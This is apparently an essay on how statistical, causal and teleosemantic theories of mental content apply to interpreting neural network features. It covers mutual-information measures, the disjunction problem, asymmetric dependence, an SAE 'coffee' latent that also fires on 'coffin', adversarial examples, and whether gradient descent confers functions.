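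For the horse unit the sum has four terms, one for each combination of horse or no horse with firing or not firing:

| | Horse | No horse |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 0.285 | −0.052 |
| Unit does not fire | −0.021 | 0.126 |

The unit's firing provides 0.34 bits of information about whether an image shows a horse, out of 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The same calculation for "horse or cow at night" gives 0.40 bits. The disjunction scores higher because the unit fires on 24 images without a horse, and 15 of them show cows at night. Those 15 are false alarms if the content is "horse" but hits if it is the disjunction.

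Eliasmith also gives a formula for the mutual information between two single events, and Scarantino adopts the same formula as his measure of how much information an individual signal carries:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)}$$

Firing carries 3.00 bits about "horse" by this measure and 2.95 about "horse or cow at night", so the order has reversed. By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the formula equals $P(r\mid s)/P(r)$, and $P(r)$ is the same for every property. The single-event measure therefore always ranks the possible contents of one signal in the same order as Usher's comparison between things in the world, so it too favors narrow kinds.

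Dretske would have objected to using the average at all. One message may be that his grandmother has had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married. We can average the amounts of information in the two messages, but not their contents. The objection is less damaging to Eliasmith because he is asking what a type of response means, so he can use statistics from many occasions without averaging their contents.

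Eliasmith excludes "horse or cow at night" differently. He points out that a cat triggers a dog representation only under certain conditions, and that across all conditions the cat is more closely tied to the representation of cats. Suppose that the 880 other images include 180 cows in daylight, and the unit fires on two of them. The mutual information between firing and "horse or cow" is then 0.18 bits, well below the 0.34 for "horse". Eliasmith rules out "cow at night" as a candidate because it specifies a stimulus condition, so we cannot examine it under all stimulus conditions.

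This requires a way to distinguish viewing conditions from properties of the thing viewed. Eliasmith leaves that to sciences such as biology, which recognises cows as a kind but not cows at night. Deferring to biologists is reasonable for cows, but the probabilities alone give no reason to treat darkness differently from horns, and a network receives both as patterns of pixels.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids the choice between contents. In his account, the informational content of a signal is the whole list of changes it makes, one for each possible state of the world. For the horse unit, the list runs:

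| State of the world | Change when the unit fires |
|---|---|
| Horse | +3.00 bits |
| Cow at night | +2.66 bits |
| Something else | −3.54 bits |

Scarantino's account of content is similar, but also includes how probable the signal makes each state. These lists leave nothing out, but it is hard to see how such a list could be inaccurate about a particular image, since it is the same whether the image that made the unit fire shows a horse or a cow.

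### The measures behind probes and labels

Interpretability researchers use several of these measures, often without saying which. A probe predicts a property from activations, so its success depends on the probability of the property given the activation. A probe with access only to the horse unit would predict "horse" whenever the unit fires, and would be correct on 971 of the 1,000 images. A probe for "horse or cow at night" would be correct on 981.

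When a researcher trains a probe by logistic regression, the loss is closely related to mutual information, which can also be written as:

$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(S\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. No probe can have an average loss, in bits, below $H(S\mid R)$. For "horse" the best possible loss is 0.13 bits, and subtracting this from the $H(S)$ of 0.47 bits gives the 0.34 bits from before. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, warns that high mutual information does not make a state a representation, because the system may not use the state in a way that depends on what the state is about.

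Accuracy also depends on the mix of images in the test set. A probe that always output "no horse" would be right 90% of the time here, so researchers often use equal numbers of images with and without the property. The horse probe then scores 96.2% and the disjunctive probe 95.3%, which reverses their order again even though the network and the probes are the same.

The top-activating examples in MaxAct show which properties are probable given a high activation, but not how probable a high activation is given a property. If a researcher drew 20 images at random from the 119 that made the unit fire, she would expect to see about 16 horses, two or three cows and one or two other things, but she would see none of the five horses that the unit missed.

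The activating examples alone give no reason to prefer a narrow label to a wide one. If every example shows a horse, then every example shows an animal, and "animal" is at least as probable as "horse" when the feature fires. An explainer model that labels the feature "horses" must be relying on examples where the feature was inactive, or on a learned standard for good descriptions.

Tests of SAE labels often run in the opposite direction, from label to activation. The sentence-writing test in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 2025 study estimates the probability of activation given the label, although the label came from examples chosen for their activation. Labels based on both a feature's inputs and its effects did best, so activating examples alone were not the best guide even to what activates a feature. The same kind of test would barely separate the two candidate labels for the horse unit.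 The unit would fire on 95% of images that match "horse" and 3% of others, and on 92% of images that match "horse or cow at night" and 1% of others.

A researcher might instead give a second model the label and some examples, half of which activate the feature, and ask it to pick out the ones that do. If the model applied the labels perfectly, it would be right 89.6% of the time with "horse" and 95.7% of the time with the disjunction.

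| Measure | "Horse" | "Horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the property given firing | 0.80 | **0.92** |
| Probability of firing given the property | **0.95** | 0.92 |
| Average mutual information | 0.34 bits | **0.40 bits** |
| Single-event mutual information | **3.00 bits** | 2.95 bits |
| Probe accuracy on all 1,000 images | 97.1% | **98.1%** |
| Probe accuracy, half the images with the property | **96.2%** | 95.3% |
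| Label accuracy, half the images activating the unit | 89.6% | **95.7%** |

### How the choice of inputs affects the answer

Most of these numbers also depend on how common each kind of image is. Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 new images from a farm with a night-time security camera. They include 100 horses, as before, but 200 cows at night and 700 other things. The unit responds to each kind at the same rate, so it fires on 95 horses, 150 cows and about 7 other images. The probability of a horse given firing falls from 0.80 to 0.38. Mutual information falls from 0.34 bits to 0.18 for "horse", and rises from 0.40 to 0.55 for the disjunction. An explainer given a random sample of the activating images would receive more cows than horses and would probably produce a different label.

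If the researcher had used only daytime photographs, the two candidates would have applied to exactly the same images, and no measure could have separated them.

Artiga and Sebastián make a similar complaint about statistical theories in general. They imagine a predator whose brain state responds to bees and also to harmless flies that look like them. If content depended on how common each insect is, killing some bees could change what the predator's state represents.

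The complaint holds for average mutual information, but less so for Usher's way of comparing things in the world. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, discusses a vulnerable animal that often takes fright when there is no danger. Suppose it takes fright at all 10 predators it meets and at 50 of 500 rustles in the grass. Only one fright in six is due to a predator. But the probability of fright is 1.0 given a predator and 0.1 given a rustle, so the state still represents predators, however many rustles there are. Similarly, the probability that the horse unit fires given a horse is 0.95 in both sets of images. The probability that it fires given the disjunction falls from 0.92 to 0.82, because the cows now count for more in the average.

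Even this probability depends on which horses are in the sample. A set with more foals, or with horses seen from behind, might give 0.7. Usher suggests assuming a neutral context, in which the circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. An experimenter who tests a neuron with a few simple stimuli can try to arrange such a context, but for a feature in a language model, it is far from obvious what collection of text would be neutral.

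Dretske's requirement of lawful dependence helps when two things occur together in a sample only by accident. If every horse in the collection stands beside a fence, and nothing else does, then "fence" and "horse" score the same on all the measures. To test whether the unit depends on the fence, a researcher can remove it from a photograph and see whether the unit still fires.

Such edits would not show whether the unit's 15 responses to cows are mistakes, because the unit really does respond to cows. Whether they are mistakes depends on which of the two contents the unit has. Using the network's training data as the standard set of inputs would stop the numbers from changing with each researcher's sample, but it would not determine which measure to use. The usual reason for favouring the training data is that training made the unit what it is, which is a fact about the unit's history as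 well as its statistics.

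## How a state can be wrong

When a cow at night makes the hypothetical horse unit fire, most people would call the firing a mistake. But the cow causes the firing just as a horse would, so a theory that derives content from causes has to explain why the unit represents "horses" and not "horses or cows at night". This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor named in 1984, and it applies to brain states as much as to units in a network.

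### The disjunction problem as an argument

Let $H$ be a state that we want to say represents a horse, such as the firing of the unit or a pattern of activity in someone's brain.

1. The content of a state is whatever causes it.
2. Horses cause $H$, and so do some cows at night.
3. Therefore the content of $H$ is "horse or cow at night".
4. A state misrepresents only if it occurs when its content is false.
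5. Whenever a cow at night causes $H$, it is true that there is a horse or a cow at night.
6. Therefore $H$ does not misrepresent when a cow at night causes it.

The argument does not depend on the cow example. Let $K$ be the set of everything that causes $H$. By the first premise, $H$ represents that something in $K$ is present. For $H$ to be wrong, something outside $K$ would have to cause it, and by definition nothing does. The argument therefore works against any theory on which every cause of a state counts towards its content. The same holds if we replace "causes" with "is lawfully connected to", as long as every such connection counts.

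To allow for error, a causal theory needs a smaller set $K^*$ inside $K$. Only the causes in $K^*$ fix the content, so $H$ can be wrong when something outside $K^*$ causes it. The theory also has to specify $K^*$ without relying on what $H$ means, or it will be circular.

Causal theories have reason to limit which causes determine what a thought is about even when there is no error. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that someone who thinks of a dog in response has made no mistake, but a causal theory still has to explain why her thought is about dogs and not about the question.

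### Ideal conditions

A tree usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years of growth. In a very bad year it may add none, and then the count will be wrong. Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that, similarly, a mental state represents whatever causes it when conditions are normal. If only horses would cause a state $H$ in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way, then $H$ represents horses. If a cow causes $H$ at night, $H$ still represents a horse, so it is false.

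Appealing to ideal conditions deals with cows mistaken for horses, but not with questions, which can make people think of dogs even under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports two objections from Fodor. The first is that a horse in good light causes $H$ under ideal conditions, so the content could just as well be "horse in good light". The second is that a state might have different contents under different conditions. Even if $H$ means "horse" by day, something has to explain why it doesn't mean "horse or cow" by night.

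It is also hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing what the state represents. Daylight seems ideal for the horse unit because the unit responds to the right animals in daylight, but we can call them the right animals only if we have already decided that the unit represents horses. We also cannot define the ideal conditions as the usual ones, because darkness would then count as ideal for a network trained on pictures from night-time wildlife cameras.

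### The learning period

In his 1981 book, Dretske proposed that a state acquires its content while the individual is learning. A teacher shows a child real horses in good conditions and corrects her until $H$ occurs for horses and for nothing else. From then on the content stays fixed, so if a cow later causes $H$, $H$ is false.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. Children use a word correctly, then wrongly, then correctly again, and adults go on learning. He also asked what would have happened if the child had met a cow at night just before her training ended. The cow would have caused $H$, so we could equally say that she had learned to produce $H$ for horses or cows at night. We could rule this out by appealing to what the teacher meant her to learn, but that intention is itself a mental state with content.

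These objections are less serious for a network. Its training stops at a definite time, even if it sometimes resumes later. If the training data had included a picture of a cow at night with the label "cow", and the network had answered "horse", the training algorithm would have adjusted the weights to make that answer less likely. The correction would depend on a label that someone had supplied, but not on anyone's intentions at that moment.

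But training corrects the network's final answer, and changes the horse unit only to the extent that it contributed to the error. The unit may have fired for many cows at night during training without causing a wrong answer, because later layers received other evidence that the animal was a cow. Dretske's proposal seems unable to exclude those cows from the unit's content.

### Asymmetric dependence

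Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, compares the causal connections with one another. Cows at night cause $H$ only because they look like horses and horses cause $H$. If horses did not cause it, cows at night would not either. But if cows at night stopped causing it, horses would carry on. The dependence runs in one direction, so Fodor called it asymmetric. On his theory, $H$ means "horse" if:

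1. it is a law that horses cause $H$;
2. anything else that actually causes $H$ does so only because horses do, and horses do not depend on it in the same way;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and not just because of how the connections arose.

Under the third condition, the theory applies only if breaking the connection from horses to $H$ would immediately break the connection from cows. This excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating does not mean "food" in the way that a thought can.

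Asymmetric dependence gives the right answer for cows at night and for the question about Fido, which can make people think of dogs only because dogs can too. It is less successful with electrodes. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that a well-placed electrode could produce the brain state directly, whether or not horses could. Researchers do the same thing to a network when they clamp a feature. Fodor's condition covers only things that actually cause $H$, so clamping would pose a problem only once someone had done it, but it would be odd if a feature lost its content the first time it was clamped.

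Another counterexample involves jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Before chemists could tell them apart, anything that stopped jadeite from causing thoughts of jade would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Neither connection depends asymmetrically on the other, so the thought cannot mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". It cannot mean "jade" either, because the connection from jade to the thought would break if the connection from either mineral did.

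Critics also ask why the dependence should hold at all. The natural explanation, that people mistake cows for horses, assumes that $H$ means "horse". A network could provide an explanation without that assumption. Suppose that the horse unit receives input from two earlier detectors, one for horse-shaped outlines and one for manes, and that either can make it fire. A cow at night triggers only the outline detector. Disconnecting that detector would stop cows from making the unit fire, but horses would still do so because they have manes. To stop horses, we would have to disconnect both detectors, which would stop cows too.

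This explains the asymmetry without mentioning content. Unfortunately, it supports the content "horse-shaped outline or mane" even more strongly. Horses make the unit fire only because they have that outline or a mane, while a toy with a mane could make it fire even if horses looked quite different.

### States that are always wrong

All three replies assume that the right cause produces the state at least some of the time. Angela Mendelovici argued in 2013 that a state could be wrong every time and still have a definite content. For example, someone might represent rocks as heavy in themselves, regardless of where they are. No rock has that property, since weight depends on gravity, but the same kinds of rock always put her in this state. Representing rocks this way would also explain why she might mistakenly expect a rock to be just as hard to lift on the moon. On a theory that requires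 the represented property to cause the state, she could not represent rocks this way.

In the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a philosopher raises a similar problem, which is that people can think about Santa Claus although no Santa exists to cause their thoughts. A reader replied that such beliefs carry information about the cultural idea of Santa, which does exist. This reply works well for a language model, because its training text contains that idea, but less well for a child, who thinks that a real man will come down the chimney.

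### Error, broader content or several contents

John applies the disjunction problem to interpretability research. Suppose a network has a feature for horses that sometimes activates for cows at night. A researcher who looks for a feature that activates if and only if a horse is present will not find one. Even if she finds the horse feature, she may conclude that it is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated contents, when it has one content and is sometimes wrong.

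A third possibility is that the feature has a single, broader content, such as "large farm animal", and its response to the cow is correct. Activations alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because under each of them the feature would activate for horses and for cows at night.

Even if Fodor's theory fails as a general account of content, it suggests a better test. The researcher can change connections in earlier layers until the feature no longer responds to horses, and see whether it still responds to cows at night. Then she can restore the connections, remove the response to cows instead, and see whether the feature still responds to horses.

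| Removing the response to horses | Removing the response to cows at night | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cows stop too | Horses continue | Error |
| Cows stop too | Horses stop too | Broader content |
| Cows continue | Horses continue | Several contents |

The results would not be conclusive, since there may be several ways to remove a response and they may give different results. The researcher should therefore also look at the feature's effects downstream. If the feature has several contents, later layers need some way to distinguish them, so its effect should vary with what else is active. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if a single feature responded to horses, cows at night, submarines and the legs of tarantulas, as long as the network had enough such features in the right arrangement.

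An odd activation may also come from the measuring tool. Another reader gave the example of an SAE latent for cats that activates on raccoons. The network's own cat detector may respond to raccoons, or the SAE's training objective may have produced a latent that only roughly matches the detector. Even if the detector does respond to raccoons, later layers may correct the error. A researcher could check whether the SAE is responsible by training several SAEs with different settings and seeing whether the cat latent always activates on raccoons.

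### The coffee latent and the coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report a real case of this kind. They studied Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using publicly available SAEs with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had labelled the latents. One latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it activated on "coffin" as well as on "coffee shop".

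If the latent represented coffee, its activation on "coffin" would be an error. The researchers tested this by steering (also called clamping) the latent. They gave the network the beginning of a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, which it normally continued with "coffin". When they pushed strongly against the latent's direction, the network used words such as "casket" instead.

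This is good evidence that the latent's activation on "coffin" is not an error. Removing a mistaken signal about coffee should make "coffin" easier to write, or make no difference. Instead, the network expressed the same meaning without the word. Ronge and colleagues concluded that the latent represents the token "coff" rather than the drink. If so, "coffee" and "coffin" activate it for the same reason, and neither activation is a mistake. The label is wrong, perhaps because most of the examples used for labelling mentioned coffee, which people write about far more often than coffins.

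The researchers found a similar latent that had a label about Morocco but activated on "morsel" and "morals". A third latent, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", is harder to explain. It also activated on exposure in photography. When the researchers pushed against its direction, the network stopped using the word "exposure" in a sentence about cameras, which suggests that the latent represents the word. But the network also stopped recommending protective glasses in a passage about chemistry experiments, which suggests that the latent has something to do with danger. The experiment does not show whether the latent combines several concepts or whether the label or the steering is at fault.

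The study does not establish how common such cases are, because Ronge and colleagues looked for examples that would test the method instead of taking a random sample. They also found latents whose labels matched both their activations and their effects, including another one for coffee.

### Mistakes as bad predictions

One reader of the dialogue proposed a way to identify errors without first settling what a feature represents. On this view, a response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose someone sees the animal and is about to shine a torch on it. If she confidently predicts a horse and the torch shows a cow, she was wrong. If she thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, then perhaps her state just means "horse or cow at night" and she made no mistake.

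This fits some networks very well. John describes an image generator that starts with a noisy picture of a cow at night and removes the noise as if the picture showed a horse. We can tell that the result is wrong by comparing it with the original photograph, pixel by pixel, without first interpreting the horse feature.

The proposal gives stranger results for a language model. A model that writes that the earth is flat has written something false, but if it is continuing a text by someone who believes this, "flat" may be an excellent prediction of the next word. Steve compares the model to Wikipedia, which contains errors only relative to what readers take its words to mean. He wants to know when a system is wrong "by its own lights", and a model that predicts the next word correctly doesn't seem to be wrong in that sense.

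Bad predictions also do not show where the mistake occurred. The horse feature might respond correctly to a horse, and a later layer might then wrongly predict a rider. The feature might also respond to a cow without causing a bad prediction, because later layers correct the error. The proposal gives a reasonable standard for the whole system, but to apply it to one feature, we would need to know what that feature contributes to the prediction.

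### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. Adding the right faint pattern to a photograph of a cow can make a classifier label it "horse", even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. This seems to be a clear case of error.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many such errors have a sensible cause. Their "features" are measurable patterns in images, so in the terms used here they are properties. Let $f(x)$ be the strength of a pattern in image $x$, on a scale where the average is zero, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A pattern is useful if it tends to go with the label:

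$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an adversary makes the most harmful small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Some patterns are useful but not robust. They predict the label in ordinary photographs, but they are so faint that an adversary can reverse them without a person noticing. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

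To show that networks use these patterns, the researchers picked a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, with obvious dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

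| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the last row, a fixed rule might label every dog as a cat, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the patterns that people do not notice, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

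When a classifier calls an altered cow a horse, it may have correctly detected a faint pattern that usually goes with horses. Its internal state is wrong if it represents "horse" but right if it represents the pattern. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues makes the second reading more plausible but does not establish it. Such patterns also do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use them, and that networks trained on these examples could not learn to classify ordinary images.

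In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some of the patterns in these results may be artefacts of the way networks process images. He compared them to lens flare in a photograph, which is neither an object in the scene nor a defect in the camera. Someone who understands how the flare arises can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, we need to know how a pattern arises before we call the network's response a discovery or a mistake.

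Later evidence gives some support to the idea of artefacts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made sets of images that contained only robust patterns or only non-robust ones, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three, which included filling in hidden parts of an image and removing noise, needed no labels. On CIFAR-10, the robust patterns gave at least 79% of the accuracy of the full images with every method, while the non-robust patterns gave as little as 31%, depending on the method.

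Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of training. That seems right, but the patterns could still be in the images. A pattern that only one kind of network can use may still predict the label, and such a network could represent it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that adversarial examples exploit interference between features. When features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose that forty other features each overlap with the horse feature by 0.05. An ordinary photograph might activate three of them at a strength of 0.5, which adds $3 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.075$ to the horse feature. A threshold of 0.1 would remove this. But an adversary who activates all forty at that strength adds 1.0, ten times the threshold.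 *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues that an adversary can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces.

To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 properties in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and training them on such examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they measured how well an SAE could reconstruct the activations, and found that reconstruction was better for more robust versions of the network. This is weaker evidence, because adversarial training may make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

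Their account can also explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues, if the alterations activate mixtures of features that are useful for ordinary images. But on their account, the horse feature may have activated for the altered cow because dozens of unrelated features each increased its activation slightly, rather than because it detected one faint pattern that goes with horses.

Under Fodor's asymmetric dependence test, the adversarial combination's activation of the horse feature does not count as a simple misfire. The other features would activate the horse feature even if horses never did, because their directions would still overlap with its direction. The combination therefore has its own connection to the feature, which would make it part of a second content. That seems wrong, since the overlap is only a side effect of fitting many features into a small space. But calling it a side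 effect assumes that the feature is there to do something else, and we cannot learn what that is from a list of its causes.

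## Function: what evolution or training selected a state to indicate

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors listen to the noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product, so a heart that pumped silently would not be malfunctioning. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it damaged.

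According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on functions of this kind. These theories offer a possible solution to the disjunction problem, because a state can fail to do what it was selected to do. If the hypothetical horse unit's function is to respond to horses, its response to a cow at night is a failure, however often it happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a definition of function by the philosopher Karen Neander. Roughly, the function of a part of an animal is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. A part's function in this sense is a fact about history and implies nothing about what ought to happen. Many philosophers also accept functions that come from learning during one lifetime.

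### Recruitment, use and response

By 1986 Dretske had decided that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He used "indicate" to mean carrying information in his strict sense, so nothing can indicate a fly that is not there. But a state can have the function of indicating flies and fail to indicate them, as a heart can fail to pump.

In Dretske's 1988 version, the function comes from learning. Suppose a young bird has an inner state that occurs when there is an insect in front of it. When the bird happens to peck while in this state, it gets food, and the reward strengthens the connection from the state to pecking. Eventually the state triggers a peck every time. Dretske called the state's occurrence the triggering cause of the peck. The structuring cause is the fact that the state indicated insects, which explains why learning recruited it to cause pecking. On his account,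 the state now represents insects because it was recruited for indicating them.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this theory cannot both fix a definite content and allow for ordinary mistakes. If the state must never occur without an insect while the bird is learning, the content is definite, but the bird can make mistakes only after it leaves the environment where it learned, whereas real learners make mistakes from the start. If a looser correlation is enough, the content is no longer definite, because the state was also correlated with houseflies, prey and small dark moving specks. "Prey" presumably correlates best with the reward, and "small dark moving speck" with the state. Millikan's theory favours the content tied to the reward, and Neander's favours the content tied to the state.

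Millikan starts with whatever uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. On her account, the content is what had to be true of the world for past consumers' responses to help them survive in the usual way. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors because there was danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. The rule is more complex for a honeybee's waggle dance, whose length and direction correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The other bees find food only if this correspondence holds.

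On this theory, a signal can be wrong most of the time and keep its content. Suppose a beaver loses 1 unit of energy by diving and would lose 100 in an attack, and only one splash in ten is due to real danger. Diving at every splash still saves $0.1 \times 100 - 1 = 9$ units per splash on average, so the splash means danger even though it is usually a false alarm.

Neander starts with the sensory system that produces the state. Its function is to respond to certain things, that is, to be changed by them. If natural selection favoured the system because it produced a state in response to something, the state represents that thing. An animal must also respond to the light from an object, but selection favoured this only as a means of responding to the object, so Neander adds that the state represents the object and not the light. Her theory limits what a state can represent to what the system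 can detect, since selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had.

### Fly, food or dark speck

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, enough of these things were nutritious for the habit to benefit them, but a frog will also snap at an airgun pellet. Whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake depends on what the frog's visual state represents.

Fodor thought that functions could not settle whether the frog's detector represents flies or small dark moving things. If the flies in the frog's pond are the only small dark moving things there, then snapping at flies helped frogs exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things, and we can describe the function either way. Neander raised a further difficulty, which arises even if the two do not coincide. The detector survived because it responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch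 them, and so feed and reproduce. Every step in this chain is part of what selection favoured.

Bergman (2021) defines an indeterminacy problem as a theory's failure to give some representations a unique content. Most current theories avoid the problem in the frog's case, but they disagree about the answer:

| Proposal | What the frog's state represents | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Mistake |
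| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No mistake |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Mistake |
| Manolo Martínez | Something like a fly | Mistake |

Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents "frog food" because the frog's prey-catching system did its job only when there was food. Neander objects that an infected fly, or a crow standing nearby, would also have prevented the snap from helping, so on Millikan's theory the content should be something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific state only if the light reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, which it does not. This reply seems to set too strict a standard for carrying information. If a dark speck carries information about food because it makes food more likely, it also makes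 uninfected food more likely, since most flies are presumably healthy.

On Neander's account, a state can still misrepresent, but less easily. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will attack an experimenter's hand, and its perceptual state then represents a large thing as a small one.

Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two theories differ more sharply. Imaginary creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that puts them in a state B when they see red, which they enjoy. Each morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for this reason. Millikan's theory implies that B represents a place free of snorf, though a kimu may never have seen a snorf, while Neander's implies that B represents red. Pietroski points out that a kimu would happily walk towards a red flag in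 a crowd of snorf. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red.

The content "red" predicts where a kimu will go next, and "free of snorf" explains why kimu with this habit still exist. Neander wants the contents that vision science uses to explain how an animal sees, and hers are better for that purpose. But that does not show that the frog's state has only the content she assigns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bergman accepts some indeterminacy in the frog's case. He thinks it resembles ordinary vagueness and does not spread to human beliefs.

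### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance in a swamp and forming an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy with them. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his parts have no selected functions. On all three theories, he has no beliefs and perceives nothing.

Most people find it hard to accept that Swampman would have no thoughts. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is mistaken, just as it would have been a mistake in 1700 to think there could be water without H₂O. If content depends on history, a creature that only looks as if it has the right history has no content. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, in which there are no Swampmen. This does not seem to answer the objection, because if Swampman could have had thoughts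 without any history of selection, having thoughts cannot simply consist in having such a history. The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* proposes a looser version of teleosemantics, on which Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can still best understand them as optimised to match the world.

Artificial networks make the problem less far-fetched. Before training, a network's weights are random, and in a layer of thousands of units one might happen to respond more to horses than to anything else. On a historical theory it represents nothing. If training then leaves its incoming weights as they are because its response is useful, the unit comes to represent horses without having changed at all. (Copying a trained network creates no such puzzle, because the copy has its weights as a result of the original's training.)

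### What gradient descent selects

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm calculates how the network's error, or loss $L$, would change if each weight were slightly larger, and then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For a weight $w$ leading into the horse unit, whose activation is $a$, the adjustment is:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial w}$$

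Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $\partial L/\partial a$ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the unit were more active. Suppose that the unit adds directly to the network's final score for "horse", with a weight of 1, and that the network converts this score into a probability $p$ with the logistic function. With the standard loss for a yes-or-no label, $\partial L/\partial a$ equals $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 if the label is "horse" and 0 if it is not. Some invented values show what happens:

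| Photograph | $p$ | $y$ | $p-y$ | Effect on the unit's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A horse | 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 | Strengthens it |
| A cow at night that the network takes for a horse | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | Weakens it |
| A cow at night that other units identify as a cow | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | Hardly changes it |

Dretske's earlier proposal, that the causes of a state during learning fix its content, could not exclude the cows in the bottom row from the unit's content, but a theory based on function can. Training strengthened the unit's response to horses because that response reduced the loss. The unit's response to some cows is a by-product, like the noise of the heart, that training did not remove.

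*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever helped to reduce the loss. However, natural selection works on random variations among many individuals, and the successful ones reproduce, whereas gradient descent calculates each change in advance and applies it to a single network, which has no offspring. Justin Garson has proposed that differential retention can count as selection even without reproduction, but gradient descent may not meet this weaker standard either, because it does not try out rival variants and keep the best.

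Gradient descent is closer to learning by feedback, which Dretske and Papineau already accept as a source of functions, than to natural selection. Teleosemantics needs a selection process in which a part's effects explain why the part is there. Gradient descent meets that need well, because its calculation directly uses the effect of a unit's activation on the loss. Whether we call this process selection seems less important.

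The training algorithm changes only weights, while the states that might have content are activations, which last for a single input. Similarly, natural selection changes which genes are common, but it does so because of what hearts and eyes do. By analogy, a feature's function is to do whatever caused training to keep the weights that produce it. Developers also select between whole networks when they release one and discard the others, but that choice is too coarse to give any one feature a function.

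An SAE's training gives its latents only the function of reconstructing activation vectors. On a historical theory, a latent can therefore represent horses only if its direction matches something in the original network that training kept because it responded to horses.

The frog's problem also arises for units that training did shape. If all and only the horses in the training photographs have a horse-shaped outline, responding to horses and responding to the outline reduce the loss equally. Adding photographs of toy horses labelled "toy" would distinguish the two, because responding to a toy would then raise the loss. Without such photographs, Millikan's theory favours "horse", because later layers gave the right answer only when there was a horse, while Neander's favours the outline, because that is what the unit can detect.

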